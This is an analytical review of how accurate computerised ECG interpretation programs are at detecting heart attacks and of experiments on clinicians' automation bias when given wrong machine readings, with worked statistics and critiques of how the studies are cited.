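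Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the program does not flag. Program 3 detects three or four fewer blocked arteries than program 1 but raises 57 fewer false alarms. Garvey and colleagues suggest that an ambulance system could choose the more sensitive or more specific program to suit local needs. None of the three comes close to detecting every blocked artery. Their true sensitivities may be lower still, because the STEMI group consisted of patients whose heart attacks the crews had already recognised, and crews were less likely to have recognised subtle ones.

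Other studies report very different figures. The table includes two smaller studies that Lai and colleagues cite, of the Inovise and Marquette 12SL programs.

| Program | Patients | Standard for a correct answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, version 27 | Los Angeles ambulances, 2011–12 | Emergency angiography was appropriate | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| Hannover | Hong Kong ambulances, 2021 | Physicians' reading of the same tracing, without the machine's | 94.6% | 87.9% |
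| Inovise | Hong Kong pilot study | Emergency department's diagnosis | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Marquette 12SL | 100 STEMI patients and 100 controls | Known STEMI or control | 58% | 100% |

A meta-analysis that Lai and colleagues cite pooled results for ambulance ECGs and found a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 74.1% to 92.3%. Such an average is of limited use to a hospital, because its machines run one program with one set of thresholds.

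The high sensitivity in Los Angeles calls for caution because Bosson and colleagues looked for the program's misses in a regional registry of patients in whom ambulance or hospital staff had identified a possible STEMI. If the program did not flag a patient and the patient was not in the registry, they counted the reading as correct. The reading would therefore usually have counted as correct even when the patient had an occlusion, if it never met the STEMI thresholds and nobody treated it as a STEMI. Garvey and colleagues looked for a responsible artery on the angiogram, which is closer to what matters for the patient.

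Measured sensitivity also depends on whether a study includes unreadable tracings. Bosson and colleagues excluded 1,046 cases in which the software gave no interpretation because of missing leads or excessive artefact, but the Marquette 12SL study kept such tracings. According to *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, the most common statements on the STEMIs that program missed were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". Both count as failures to detect a STEMI, but neither is as reassuring as "normal", and the first suggests that the ECG should be repeated. A sensitivity of 58% therefore does not mean that the software labelled the other 42% of STEMIs normal.

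In the Hong Kong study, the number of STEMIs the program missed depended on the standard used to judge it. The physicians who set the main standard saw only the ambulance tracing, and they classed STEMI equivalents (patterns such as de Winter T waves that suggest an occlusion without the usual ST elevation) as "not STEMI". By that standard the program missed about 6 of 112 STEMIs. Judged against the final hospital diagnosis, it missed 22 of about 116 (a total implied by the published percentages), a sensitivity of roughly 81%. The comparison with the hospital diagnosis is more useful to a physician who wants to know whether an unflagged patient is having a heart attack, because the comparison with the physicians' readings measures how well the program applies the STEMI criteria to a tracing.

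Counting false flags raises a similar problem. In Los Angeles the software flagged 1,193 patients, and hospital records supported only 482 of the flags, or 40%. The researchers then reviewed the other 711 and decided that 126 had been reasonable grounds for emergency angiography, mostly because the tracing showed definite or borderline ST elevation in the pattern of a blocked artery. That raised the PPV to 51%. The lower figure is preferable if a flag is right only when the patient has an artery to reopen. Bosson and colleagues defend the higher one, arguing that a machine cannot be expected to outperform the physician who decides on angiography from the same ECG.

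In Hong Kong the PPV was only 29.4%, even though STEMI was more than three times as common among the patients there as in Los Angeles. The PPV was lower because the program was less specific, falsely flagging about 12% of patients without a STEMI, against 1.3% in Los Angeles. With the Los Angeles error rates, about 79% of the flags in Hong Kong would have been correct. This comparison is rough, because the Los Angeles crews also recorded ECGs for complaints other than chest pain, and those patients may be easier to classify. Even so, a physician who moves between hospitals could reasonably trust a flag from one machine far more than the same flag from another.

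All of these programs apply fixed rules. Machine-learning programs have done better in retrospective tests on stored tracings, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*.

### Errors of every kind in 526 patients

Studies of STEMI flags don't cover the rest of the printed reading. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, checked the whole reading from a Spacelabs Cardioexpress SL12 for 526 Polish adults with various cardiovascular complaints. Specially trained medical students read each tracing, and two cardiologists then verified the students' interpretation without seeing the machine's.

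The paper reports that the machine misread about 39% of the ECGs, but its counts are slightly inconsistent. It lists 319 correct and 208 incorrect readings, a total of 527, for 526 patients. It describes the type of error for only 193 of the incorrect readings (37% of 526) and does not explain the other 15. With either count, the machine's reading contained some error in more than a third of the patients.

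Among the 193 misread tracings, the software missed an abnormality in 112 and invented one in 111, with 30 tracings containing both kinds of error. It missed signs of ischaemia (reduced blood flow to the heart muscle) in 43 patients and reported them falsely in 31. The paper gives these as 22.3% and 16.1% of the misread tracings, which equal 8.2% and 5.9% of all 526 patients. None of these percentages is the software's miss rate for ischaemia, which would be the 43 misses divided by the number of patients who really had it.

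"Ischaemia" here covers ST elevation, ST depression, T-wave changes and traces of old heart attacks, so the 43 misses may include few or no blocked arteries. The machine misread 46% of the tracings from patients aged 60 or over and 32% of those from younger patients. Patients with falsely reported ischaemia had a higher average body mass index (29.8) than patients whose tracings had other errors (27.0).

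Katoh and colleagues found a far lower error rate when they reviewed 50,000 consecutive ECGs from Japanese medical check-ups: 1,108, or 2.2%, had an inappropriate machine diagnosis. Most people at a check-up have a normal heart, so a printout of "normal" is usually correct. The Polish patients had come with complaints, more than half had high blood pressure, and any disagreement about rhythm, conduction or chamber size counted as an error. The most common mistake in the Japanese series was a false report of a recent or old heart attack, which made up 29.3% of the errors, or about 325 people. Missed changes in the ST segment or T wave made up 13.6%, or about 150.

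### Tracings that the machine labels "normal" at triage

When the software misses a STEMI, it usually still labels the tracing something other than "normal". The label may be "abnormal" or "nonspecific", which at least gives the physician a reason to look. "Normal" is a stronger claim, and several hospitals have studied whether physicians can wait to review tracings with that label.

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017) collected 855 triage ECGs at the University of North Carolina over 16 weeks in 2014 and 2015 for *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*. The Marquette 12SL software labelled 222 of them "normal ECG". A cardiologist's final interpretation differed for 13 of these. Two emergency physicians, unaware of the study's purpose, judged whether any of the 13 would have changed the patient's care at triage. One of them would have given one patient a bed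 immediately. If that tracing counts as an error, 221 of 222 were correct, and the paper reports a negative predictive value of 99%, with a confidence interval of 97% to 99%.

That study used physicians' readings of the tracing as the standard, so "normal" counted as correct even if the patient had an occlusion that the cardiologist could not see. If the cardiologist saw the software's printed label first, as is usual, the label may have influenced the interpretation and made the software look more accurate than it was.

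Deutsch and colleagues tested the same program on about ten times as many tracings between 2018 and 2021, with 1,170 labelled "normal" and 1,105 "otherwise normal". The cardiologists disagreed with 74 of the labels, or 3.3%, but read none of those tracings as a STEMI. The researchers also checked the patients' records and found no discharge diagnosis of STEMI or of any other acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the unstable chest pain that can precede one). This makes the study more convincing than the earlier one, because a discharge diagnosis draws on more than the first ECG. But the researchers did not follow patients after the visit, so they would have missed a heart attack diagnosed at another hospital a day later.

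Deutsch and colleagues report an NPV of 100% for STEMI with a lower confidence limit of 99.6%, so up to 4 in every 1,000 tracings with these labels could still come from a patient with a STEMI. The published limit is cautious, since the usual exact calculation for no events in 2,275 gives about 99.84%. They conclude that such tracings can wait until a physician sees the patient, but acknowledge that they did not address occlusion MI.

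Some emergency physicians reject that conclusion. *Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as "Normal" by the computer?*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a 30-year-old man with severe chest pain whose ECG the computer labeled "normal". It showed ST elevation in the leads that view the lower wall and ST depression in aVL, a combination that pointed to a heart attack although the elevation was below the STEMI thresholds. The emergency physician still looked at the tracing and ordered another, which showed an obvious STEMI 15 minutes later. The circumflex artery was completely blocked. The post does not identify the program, so the case is not evidence against Marquette 12SL in particular. Its author also had a conflict of interest in criticizing older programs, having been working with a company that develops neural-network software for reading ECGs.

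The post fairly objects that 222 normal tracings are far too few to justify leaving them unread. It then misreads the confidence interval as a good chance that the computer misses 3% of significant abnormalities. A lower limit of 97% means that up to 3% of the tracings labelled "normal" might be significantly abnormal. It does not give the share of all significant abnormalities that the computer labels "normal", which could be much smaller or larger.

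### How a high NPV can coexist with missed heart attacks

In a hypothetical department, 50 of 10,000 triage ECGs come from patients with an occlusion. The software labels 2,500 of the tracings "normal", including two from patients with an occlusion.

| | Occlusion | No occlusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "normal" | 2 | 2,498 | 2,500 |
| Any other reading | 48 | 7,452 | 7,500 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

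The NPV is 2,498 out of 2,500, or 99.92%, but the software called 2 of the 50 occlusions (4%) normal. As in the earlier clinic example, the NPV is high mostly because the disease is rare. If the department had picked 2,500 tracings at random and labeled them all "normal", about 12 or 13 would have been occlusions, and the NPV would still have been 99.5%.

A small study would probably find no occlusions. Two occlusions in 2,500 normal tracings is a rate of 0.08%, so a sample of 222 would be expected to contain 0.18 of them (222 × 0.0008) and would have about an 84% chance of containing none. A sample of 2,275 would be expected to contain 1.8, but would still have a 16% chance of containing none. Researchers who found no occlusions would need about 3,750 normal tracings to rule out a rate of 0.08% with 95% confidence, which in this department would mean recording 15,000 triage ECGs.

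The same figures can support letting normal tracings wait. The department would avoid 2,500 interruptions, each of which can harm the patient the physician is already treating, but care would be delayed for two patients with an occlusion. A later post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog nevertheless calls it erroneous to conclude that these tracings need no physician's review. The disagreement is partly about how much harm the delay would do, which the NPV does not measure. The other 48 occlusions are among the 7,500 tracings without a "normal" label, but the software may have flagged only some of them as a STEMI. The rest would reach the physician with a vaguer heading such as "nonspecific".

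Researchers can estimate the 4% by starting with patients who had a proven occlusion and looking up what the machine printed on their first ECG. Triage studies that collect only normal tracings cannot provide this estimate.

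## What experiments show when clinicians are given a wrong machine reading

In two experiments, doctors in training accepted wrong machine readings 31% to 68% of the time. Wrong readings generally made people less accurate and correct ones made them more accurate, but how much depended on how well they read ECGs without help. None of the experiments reports how often readers miss a STEMI because the software failed to flag it.

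### How far a wrong reading lowers accuracy

In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave 23 ECGs to 30 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training). In this randomised crossover trial, each resident worked both with and without the machine reading, in random order. Residents identified 48.9% of the findings correctly without the machine reading and 55.4% with it.

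That modest gain combines two opposite effects. When the machine's reading was right, seeing it raised the residents' accuracy from 53.1% to 68.1%. When the reading was wrong, their accuracy fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, although this drop could be due to chance (P = 0.13).

The effect on agreement was much clearer. Residents agreed with the machine's wrong readings 34.6% of the time when they couldn't see them and 67.7% of the time when they could. About half of the agreement would have occurred anyway, and the other 33 points came from showing the reading. This rise does not imply an equal loss of accuracy. With the wrong reading visible, agreement (67.7%) and accuracy (48.3%) add up to more than 100%, so they must have been scored on different things. A resident might, for instance, copy one false statement and still name the real findings on the same tracing.

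In *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation*, Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001) asked ten junior emergency doctors to read 50 ECGs each, half of them with a computer report. The doctors made major errors in 18.4% of readings with the report and 22.4% without it, which was not a significant difference. With only 250 readings on each side, the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit, so it is weak evidence that machine readings make little difference, although it is sometimes taken that way. It also provides very little evidence about the effect of wrong readings, because the computer made only two major errors in the 50 tracings.

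*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic, with 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology. The researchers removed the printed diagnoses from 100 tracings, and each fellow read all 100 in three phases, four weeks apart. In one phase, the fellows received no suggestion. In another, they received a single suggestion, which was deliberately wrong for half the tracings. In the last phase, they chose from four suggestions, one of which was right. Half the fellows started with the unaided phase and half with the single suggestion.

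The fellows accepted nearly 90% of the single suggestions that were correct. When a single suggestion was wrong, cardiology fellows accepted it 30.7% of the time and the other fellows 42.3%. Single suggestions still raised overall accuracy, because the gain from correct ones was larger than the loss from wrong ones.

Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed 9,000 ECG interpretations by cardiology and other fellows under the same three conditions. Thirty readers each interpreting 100 tracings in three phases would also produce 9,000 interpretations. The papers share most of their authors and acknowledge the same Czech project, so they almost certainly describe one experiment. We should therefore treat the second paper as further analysis of the first result, not as independent confirmation.

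Bond and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others when the suggestion was wrong. Those drops look too large for a comparison with unaided reading. In the earlier paper's statistical model, the odds ratios for a correct answer were 1.40 with no suggestion, 10.87 with a correct one and 4.43 with four suggestions, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The baseline must be the wrong suggestion, because it is the only condition without an odds ratio.

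A fellow who reads half the tracings correctly without help has odds of 1. A wrong suggestion divides those odds by 1.40, to 0.71, which lowers accuracy to about 42%. This loss of 8 points would not be much larger at any other starting accuracy. A correct suggestion multiplies the original odds by 10.87/1.40, or about 7.8, which raises accuracy to 89%. Accuracy is then 47 points lower with a wrong suggestion than with a correct one, which is close to the published drops. Bond and colleagues' figures therefore probably compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, and most of each drop would come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. The calculation is approximate because the model pools both groups of fellows and adjusts for their experience and confidence.

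### Paramedics deciding whether an ECG shows a STEMI

The trial most relevant to ST elevation, *The Recognition of STEMI by Paramedics and the Effect of Computer inTerpretation* (Pilbery, Teare and colleagues, 2016), tested paramedics. It used 48 ambulance ECGs that showed either a STEMI or a condition that resembles one. Each ECG carried a message printed by a real machine, and half of the messages were wrong. Two senior emergency doctors set the correct answers.

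Each paramedic read 12 of the ECGs on a website, with 60 seconds for each, and answered whether the pattern was consistent with STEMI. Some tracings showed the machine's message and others had it removed. At least two weeks later, the paramedic read the same 12 again, this time with messages only on the tracings that had lacked them before. 150 paramedics finished both rounds, giving 1,800 pairs of answers.

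| Experiment | Machine reading | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, residents | Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% | +15.0 |
| Tsai and colleagues, residents | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 |
| Pilbery and colleagues, paramedics | Correct | 84.2% | 87.2% | +3.0 |
| Pilbery and colleagues, paramedics | Wrong | 76.7% | 71.0% | −5.7 |

Many paramedics changed their answers for no obvious reason. When the message was wrong, 128 answers were correct only with the message hidden, but 77 were correct only with it visible. Wrong messages probably did not often help paramedics reach the right answer. People sometimes read the same difficult tracing differently the second time, so the net loss of 51 correct answers out of 900 is a better estimate of the message's effect than the 128. Correct messages produced a net gain of 27 correct answers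 out of 900.

Pilbery and colleagues allowed for the fact that answers tend to be similar when they come from the same paramedic or concern the same ECG. Wrong messages still reduced the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81), but the benefit of correct messages became uncertain (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 4.91). This was a feasibility study for a larger trial, and about 40% of enrolled paramedics did not finish.

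When the paramedics couldn't see the machine's message, they were also less accurate on the tracings it had misread (77% correct) than on the others (84%). People and software therefore tended to misread the same tracings, which limits how many of the machine's errors clinicians can catch by over-reading.

### Whether expertise protects the reader

Cardiology training probably gives some protection, but the direct evidence from ECGs is weak. The difference in Brno between 30.7% and 42.3% agreement with wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). Bond and colleagues conclude that automation bias affects less expert physicians more. They may well be right, but 15 people in each group are too few to establish it. Both groups were also fairly inexperienced, averaging 36 and 28 months of practice, so the experiment can't show how senior cardiologists respond.

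Cardiology fellows read more accurately than the others without help, but correct suggestions almost removed the difference. In a larger study, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) similarly found that a machine reading raised accuracy by 10.9% among cardiology fellows and 19.9% among medical students. People who know less have more to gain from good advice, but they aren't necessarily worse at rejecting bad advice. Either would make them appear more dependent on the machine.

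The best comparison across levels of experience comes from mammography. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience clearly helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. As in the Czech analysis, these drops overstate the harm relative to unaided reading because they compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice.

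Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The Brno fellows rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10. Among the cardiology fellows, the correlation between confidence and performance (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.21 without suggestions and 0.12 with wrong ones. They were also slightly less sure of correct answers when they disagreed with the machine. Their average confidence in correct answers was 7.76 after a wrong suggestion and 8.40 after a correct one.

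Cardiology fellows also stayed more confident than the others when they made errors that the researchers graded as dangerous. A misled expert may therefore sound more convincing to colleagues than a novice misled in the same way.

### How often the machine must be right to help on average

A study can easily show an average gain from computer readings when most of them are correct. Kashou and colleagues tested 892 people, including doctors, students and nurses, on 30 ECGs with brief clinical statements. When the participants read the same ECGs again with a computer interpretation, accuracy rose by 15.1% and they took 52 seconds less per tracing. Because the computer interpretation always came second, familiarity with the tracings may explain some of the improvement, particularly the time saved. The published abstract gives no separate result for ECGs that the computer misread, so the overall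 gain doesn't show how much harm its errors did.

Martínez-Losas, Higueras and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Computerized Interpretation of an Electrocardiogram Reading*, likewise found that a correct automated interpretation roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 2.09). To know whether a machine helps overall, we have to weigh the benefit of correct readings against the harm of wrong ones.

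Let *g* be the number of points that readers gain from a correct machine reading, *l* the number they lose from a wrong one, and *p* the share of machine readings that are correct. The average change in accuracy is then:

Average change = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

Seeing the machine's reading improves readers' accuracy on average only if the share of correct readings, *p*, exceeds *l* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain in accuracy when the machine is right and *l* is the loss when it is wrong. Pilbery's paramedics gained 27 correct answers per 900 when the machine was right and lost 51 per 900 when it was wrong, so their break-even share was 51 / (27 + 51), or about 65%. The trial fixed the share at 50%, so accuracy fell slightly when the messages were visible, from 1,448 correct answers to 1,424.

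The 65% estimate has a 95% interval of about 43% to 88%, assuming all the answers are independent. They are clustered, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The break-even share also varies with the readers and the task. Tsai's residents gained 15.0 points from correct readings and lost 8.4 from wrong ones, so their break-even share was 36%. They started near 50% accuracy and had more room to improve than the paramedics, who already read more than 80% of the tracings correctly. A correct reading can also give a resident a diagnosis they would not have thought of, whereas a paramedic only has to choose between "STEMI" and "not STEMI". A mediocre program could therefore help a weak reader and slightly harm a good one.

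The 65% should be compared with a program's accuracy on STEMI alone, because that was the only question the paramedics answered. The Los Angeles program made about 630 known errors on that question in 44,611 cases, so it was right almost 99% of the time. At that rate the paramedics' accuracy would rise by nearly 3 points, if the effects measured in the trial still applied. In the Polish study by Kraik and colleagues, about 61% of the machine readings were free of errors, but that figure covers the whole reading, so it doesn't show that the paramedics were better off without the software.

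The trial's results probably wouldn't apply to most ambulance ECGs, which are easier to read than the STEMIs and look-alikes it used. Tracings that the machine flags are more like those in the trial, and the machine is much less accurate on them. Only 51% of the Los Angeles flags and 29% of the Hong Kong flags were correct, both below the paramedics' break-even share. So a program could quite possibly improve accuracy across all patients and still make clinicians less accurate on the tracings it flags. To confirm this, researchers would have to measure the effects of correct and false flags separately from those of missing ones.

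The calculation also weights all errors equally, so a false alarm that sends a patient for an unnecessary angiogram counts the same as a STEMI that a paramedic misses.

### How far the laboratory differs from the clinic

Half of the single suggestions in Brno and half of the messages in the paramedic trial were wrong. Readers who notice that a machine is often wrong have good reason to distrust it, even if nobody tells them which answers were right. Clinicians have more reason to trust most hospital software, because it is usually correct on ordinary tracings. They might therefore accept a larger share of its errors than the participants did.

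The wrong suggestions in Brno were deliberate, and some may have been easy to reject. A doctor would probably not accept "paced rhythm" on a tracing with no sign of a pacemaker. Software errors tend to look more plausible, such as a STEMI flag on an ECG with early repolarisation. The paramedic trial avoided this problem by using real messages, though the researchers still chose what proportion were wrong.

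None of the participants had a patient in front of them, and the Brno fellows received no clinical history. A physician who can see that the patient is grey and sweating may question a reassuring printout, but vague symptoms could make "normal" easier to accept. Measuring only reading accuracy can also miss part of the harm. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) found that a false reading changed residents' treatment choices without affecting their interpretation.

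These experiments are also better suited to detecting automation bias than complacency, because most participants had no other work to distract them from the ECGs. The results may therefore underestimate how many STEMIs physicians miss on a busy shift.

### Whether any experiment isolates a missed STEMI

Pilbery's trial came close to measuring this. Each paramedic read three STEMIs that the machine had missed and three look-alikes that it had wrongly labelled STEMI. The 150 paramedics who finished therefore gave 450 pairs of answers for each kind of machine error, but the paper combines the results for the two kinds.

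The pooled result doesn't show how large the omission effect was. If all 51 lost answers came from ECGs where the machine missed a STEMI, its failure to flag them lowered detection by 11 points (51/450). If half did, the loss was about 6 points, and if all 51 came from false alarms, there was no omission effect. Pilbery and colleagues also don't separate the missed STEMIs headed "normal" from those with a vaguer heading, though the two headings might affect paramedics differently.

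The Brno experiment can't settle the question either. Only 10 of its 100 tracings came from patients with an acute coronary syndrome, and Novotny and colleagues considered such groups too small to analyse separately. One of the 10 showed both right bundle branch block and ST elevation from a heart attack in the side wall, and the researchers counted it as dangerously incorrect to report only the block. With enough tracings of this kind, they could have tested whether a suggestion of "right bundle branch block" made fellows stop looking before they reached the ST segment.

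Eye tracking could show directly whether readers stop looking at the ECG when they are given a diagnosis. In *Tell Me or Show Me* (2025), Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues gave 23 physicians nine ECGs each: three without support, three with the relevant segments marked, and three with a written diagnosis. Average accuracy was 56% without support and 80% with the written diagnosis. The physicians spent about the same share of their viewing time on the relevant segments in both conditions, 31% and 32%, though the researchers could use the gaze data from only 18 of them.

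This is mild evidence against the idea that any printed diagnosis makes people look less carefully. But the diagnosis in that experiment was always correct and showed physicians what to look for, which a false "normal" does not do. Physicians still rejected the correct diagnosis some of the time, and their accuracy was 80%. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some may have ignored it because they could not find the supporting evidence on the tracing.

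The wider eye-tracking literature is mostly about readers' skill. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* covers 19 studies with 573 participants, found in searches up to September 2025. Experts looked at important leads such as V1, V2 and II sooner than novices did and scanned the page more efficiently.

Recent work on AI readers has mostly examined other questions, such as whether AI or physicians read ECGs more accurately. The SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast, reviewed a comparison of 95 physicians with an AI program on difficult ECGs, including patterns equivalent to STEMI. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* also compared interventional cardiologists with AI. Such studies don't show what physicians do after they see a wrong AI reading.

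In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six physicians read 403 ECGs, and their average accuracy and sensitivity rose when they had the AI's help. But the study tested detection of cardiomyopathy (a disorder of the heart muscle) rather than ST elevation, and the average gains don't show how the physicians read the cases that the AI had missed.

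An experiment planned for late 2025 was designed to come closer to isolating the omission effect. In *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025), about 130 physicians and medical students would first diagnose ECGs alone, then diagnose others with an AI's estimated probability of a heart attack. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results. The planned outcomes include the false-negative rate, the share of heart attacks that participants miss. To isolate the effect, the researchers would need to report that rate separately for heart attacks to which the AI gave a low probability, and compare it with unaided readings of equally difficult tracings.

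## Reporting a finding the reader cannot see

An incorrect computer flag can end up in a clinician's report even if the clinician never saw the finding. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, including a junior doctor who had recently reviewed an ECG with "STEMI" printed at the top. The doctor was terrified and recalled that "for the life of me, I could not see the STEMI". The researchers don't report what the doctor did next or whether the patient was having a heart attack.

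A doctor in that position can overrule the machine, ask a more experienced colleague, or let the diagnosis stand. Letting it stand takes the least effort and can feel like the safest choice.

### How a false statement enters the record

Physicians usually over-read an ECG by editing the machine's text, so a wrong statement stays in the report unless someone removes it. Emergency Medicine Cases quotes an ECG expert's advice to go through the computer's statements one by one, ticking the accurate ones and deleting, changing or adding to the rest. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* uses 159,630 reports from Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital where physicians typed their corrections as free text.

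Once a physician has signed the report, later readers can't tell whether the physician saw the ST elevation it describes, trusted the software's reading, or signed without looking. The words in the record are the same in all three cases.

A post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, *Computer often fails to diagnose atrial fibrillation in ventricular paced rhythm*, describes an elderly patient who came to hospital with a massive stroke. On an earlier ECG, the computer had reported that a pacemaker was driving both the upper and lower chambers of the heart. A pacemaker usually leaves a narrow spike on the tracing each time it fires, but this tracing had none for the upper chambers. The physician who reviewed the computer's reading still repeated its statement. The patient probably had atrial fibrillation, which nobody had diagnosed before the stroke. In this condition, the upper chambers quiver instead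 of contracting, and clots can form inside them.

The post suggests that the physician assumed a pacing signal was there because the computer had detected it. That is plausible, but the physician may not have checked. On another of the patient's earlier ECGs, the computer reading included no statement about the upper chambers, and the over-reading physician also missed the fibrillation. So the false statement may not be why the diagnosis was missed.

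### Why deleting a flag can feel riskier than leaving it

A physician who worries about blame has a reason to keep a computer's STEMI flag even when it is probably false. If the physician deletes the flag and the patient turns out to have a blocked artery, the record shows that the computer was right and who removed its diagnosis. If the physician keeps a false flag, an angiogram will probably show open arteries, and the physician can say that it was better to be careful.

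*12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs) in ambulance services* (2025), a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes the death of a 29-year-old woman who had been vomiting and had pain in her chest and arm. The ambulance monitor's software indicated a probable heart attack in the front wall of the heart. The paramedic and the emergency medical technician, each with more than eight years' experience, read the ECG as normal and told her so, and she decided not to go to hospital. Later that day she went into cardiac arrest and died. The coroner raised concerns about how the crew had interpreted the ECG and how they had used the automatic reading.

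HSSIB relied on the coroner's report and did not investigate the incident itself. Deaths like this one also make overruling the software seem to go wrong more often than it does. When a crew correctly rejects a false flag, the patient is fine and no coroner writes a report. A junior doctor is therefore more likely to hear about a flag that was wrongly rejected than about the many rejected correctly.

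### Acting on a flag without changing the reading

A false machine reading can change treatment even if it has little effect on the written interpretation. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten gave 105 internal and emergency medicine residents a short case about a patient with chest pain. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG, but some included a false machine reading and others had none.

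A blog post, *Article review* (2010), reproduces the false reading. It listed "inferior injury or acute infarct" as a possibility to consider, with "ACUTE MI" below it between rows of asterisks. The residents had to classify the ECG as diagnostic of ischaemia or infarction, nondiagnostic, or normal, and choose between urgent revascularisation (restoring blood flow through the artery), maximal drug treatment for ischaemia, and minimal drug treatment. The correct answers were "nondiagnostic" and minimal treatment, because the patient had pericarditis and her coronary arteries were normal.

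The false reading had no significant effect on how the residents classified the ECG (P = 0.62), but it did affect how many of them recommended urgent revascularisation:

| Residents | With the false reading | With no machine reading | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 105 | 30% | 10% | 0.01 |
| The 48 who called the ECG diagnostic | 54% | 25% | 0.048 |

The rise from 25% to 54% therefore applies only to residents who had already misread the ECG as showing ischaemia or infarction. Among all residents, the rise was from 10% to 30%.

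The abstract gives percentages without counts. The figures for the 48 residents fit 15 out of 28 with the false reading and 5 out of 20 without it, and those counts also reproduce the published P value. If they are right, about 17 residents with the false reading recommended revascularisation, and all but about two of them had called the ECG diagnostic. The false reading seems mainly to have pushed residents who already suspected a heart attack towards more aggressive treatment.

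The same counts would mean that about 50% of the residents with the false reading called the ECG diagnostic, against about 41% of the others. A trial this small could easily produce a nine-point gap by chance, but it also can't rule out a moderate effect on interpretation, so saying that the false reading changed only the treatment goes too far.

It can still be consistent to reject a diagnosis and act on it, because reporting a STEMI requires more certainty than treating a possible one. Let *p* be the doctor's estimate of the chance that the patient has a STEMI, *B* the benefit of urgent angiography if the patient does, and *H* the harm if the patient doesn't. Angiography is worthwhile on average when:

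*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold for angiography is 10%. Suppose a doctor looks at an unlabelled ECG and puts the chance of a STEMI at 5%, but would put it at 20% after seeing a flag. The doctor thinks a STEMI is unlikely either way and would call the ECG nondiagnostic, but would send the patient for angiography only after seeing the flag.

The higher estimate is automation bias only if the machine's track record doesn't justify it. A doctor can also respond to a 20% chance with something less drastic than an immediate angiogram, such as repeating the ECG or calling a cardiologist, but the residents didn't have those options.

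Southern and Arnsten used a single ECG and a paper case, so the size of the effect may be particular to that tracing.

### False atrial fibrillation in hospital records

The best-documented uncorrected machine readings concern atrial fibrillation, which typically appears on an ECG as an irregular heartbeat without P waves. Experts can usually tell whether it was present by rereading the stored tracing, but they may need an angiogram to tell whether an artery was blocked. The consequences of a misreading are also easy to find in medical records, because doctors often treat atrial fibrillation with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but increase the risk of bleeding.

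Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, retrieved 2,298 ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 patients. The computer was wrong about 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the physician who ordered the ECG failed to correct the reading. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, such as anticoagulants or drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

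Later authors have cited these results inconsistently. Bittencourt writes that physicians in a 2004 study failed to correct more than two-thirds of the tracings, and that a third of the false diagnoses led to inappropriate drugs. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language models in medicine, puts the uncorrected share at a quarter and inappropriate treatment at 10%. The original study supports the figures in *Black Box Warning*.

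Bittencourt may have reversed his "two-thirds," since physicians corrected the reading in 76% of the misread patients. His "one-third" is harder to explain. The 39 patients who received inappropriate treatment were 10% of all those with a false reading and 42% of those whose reading went uncorrected. He doesn't cite Bogun and colleagues. For the claim, he cites two studies of how people monitor automated systems, one of them in a flight simulator. His general warning doesn't depend on the "two-thirds" figure, but anyone who repeats it will greatly overstate how often physicians left the error in place.

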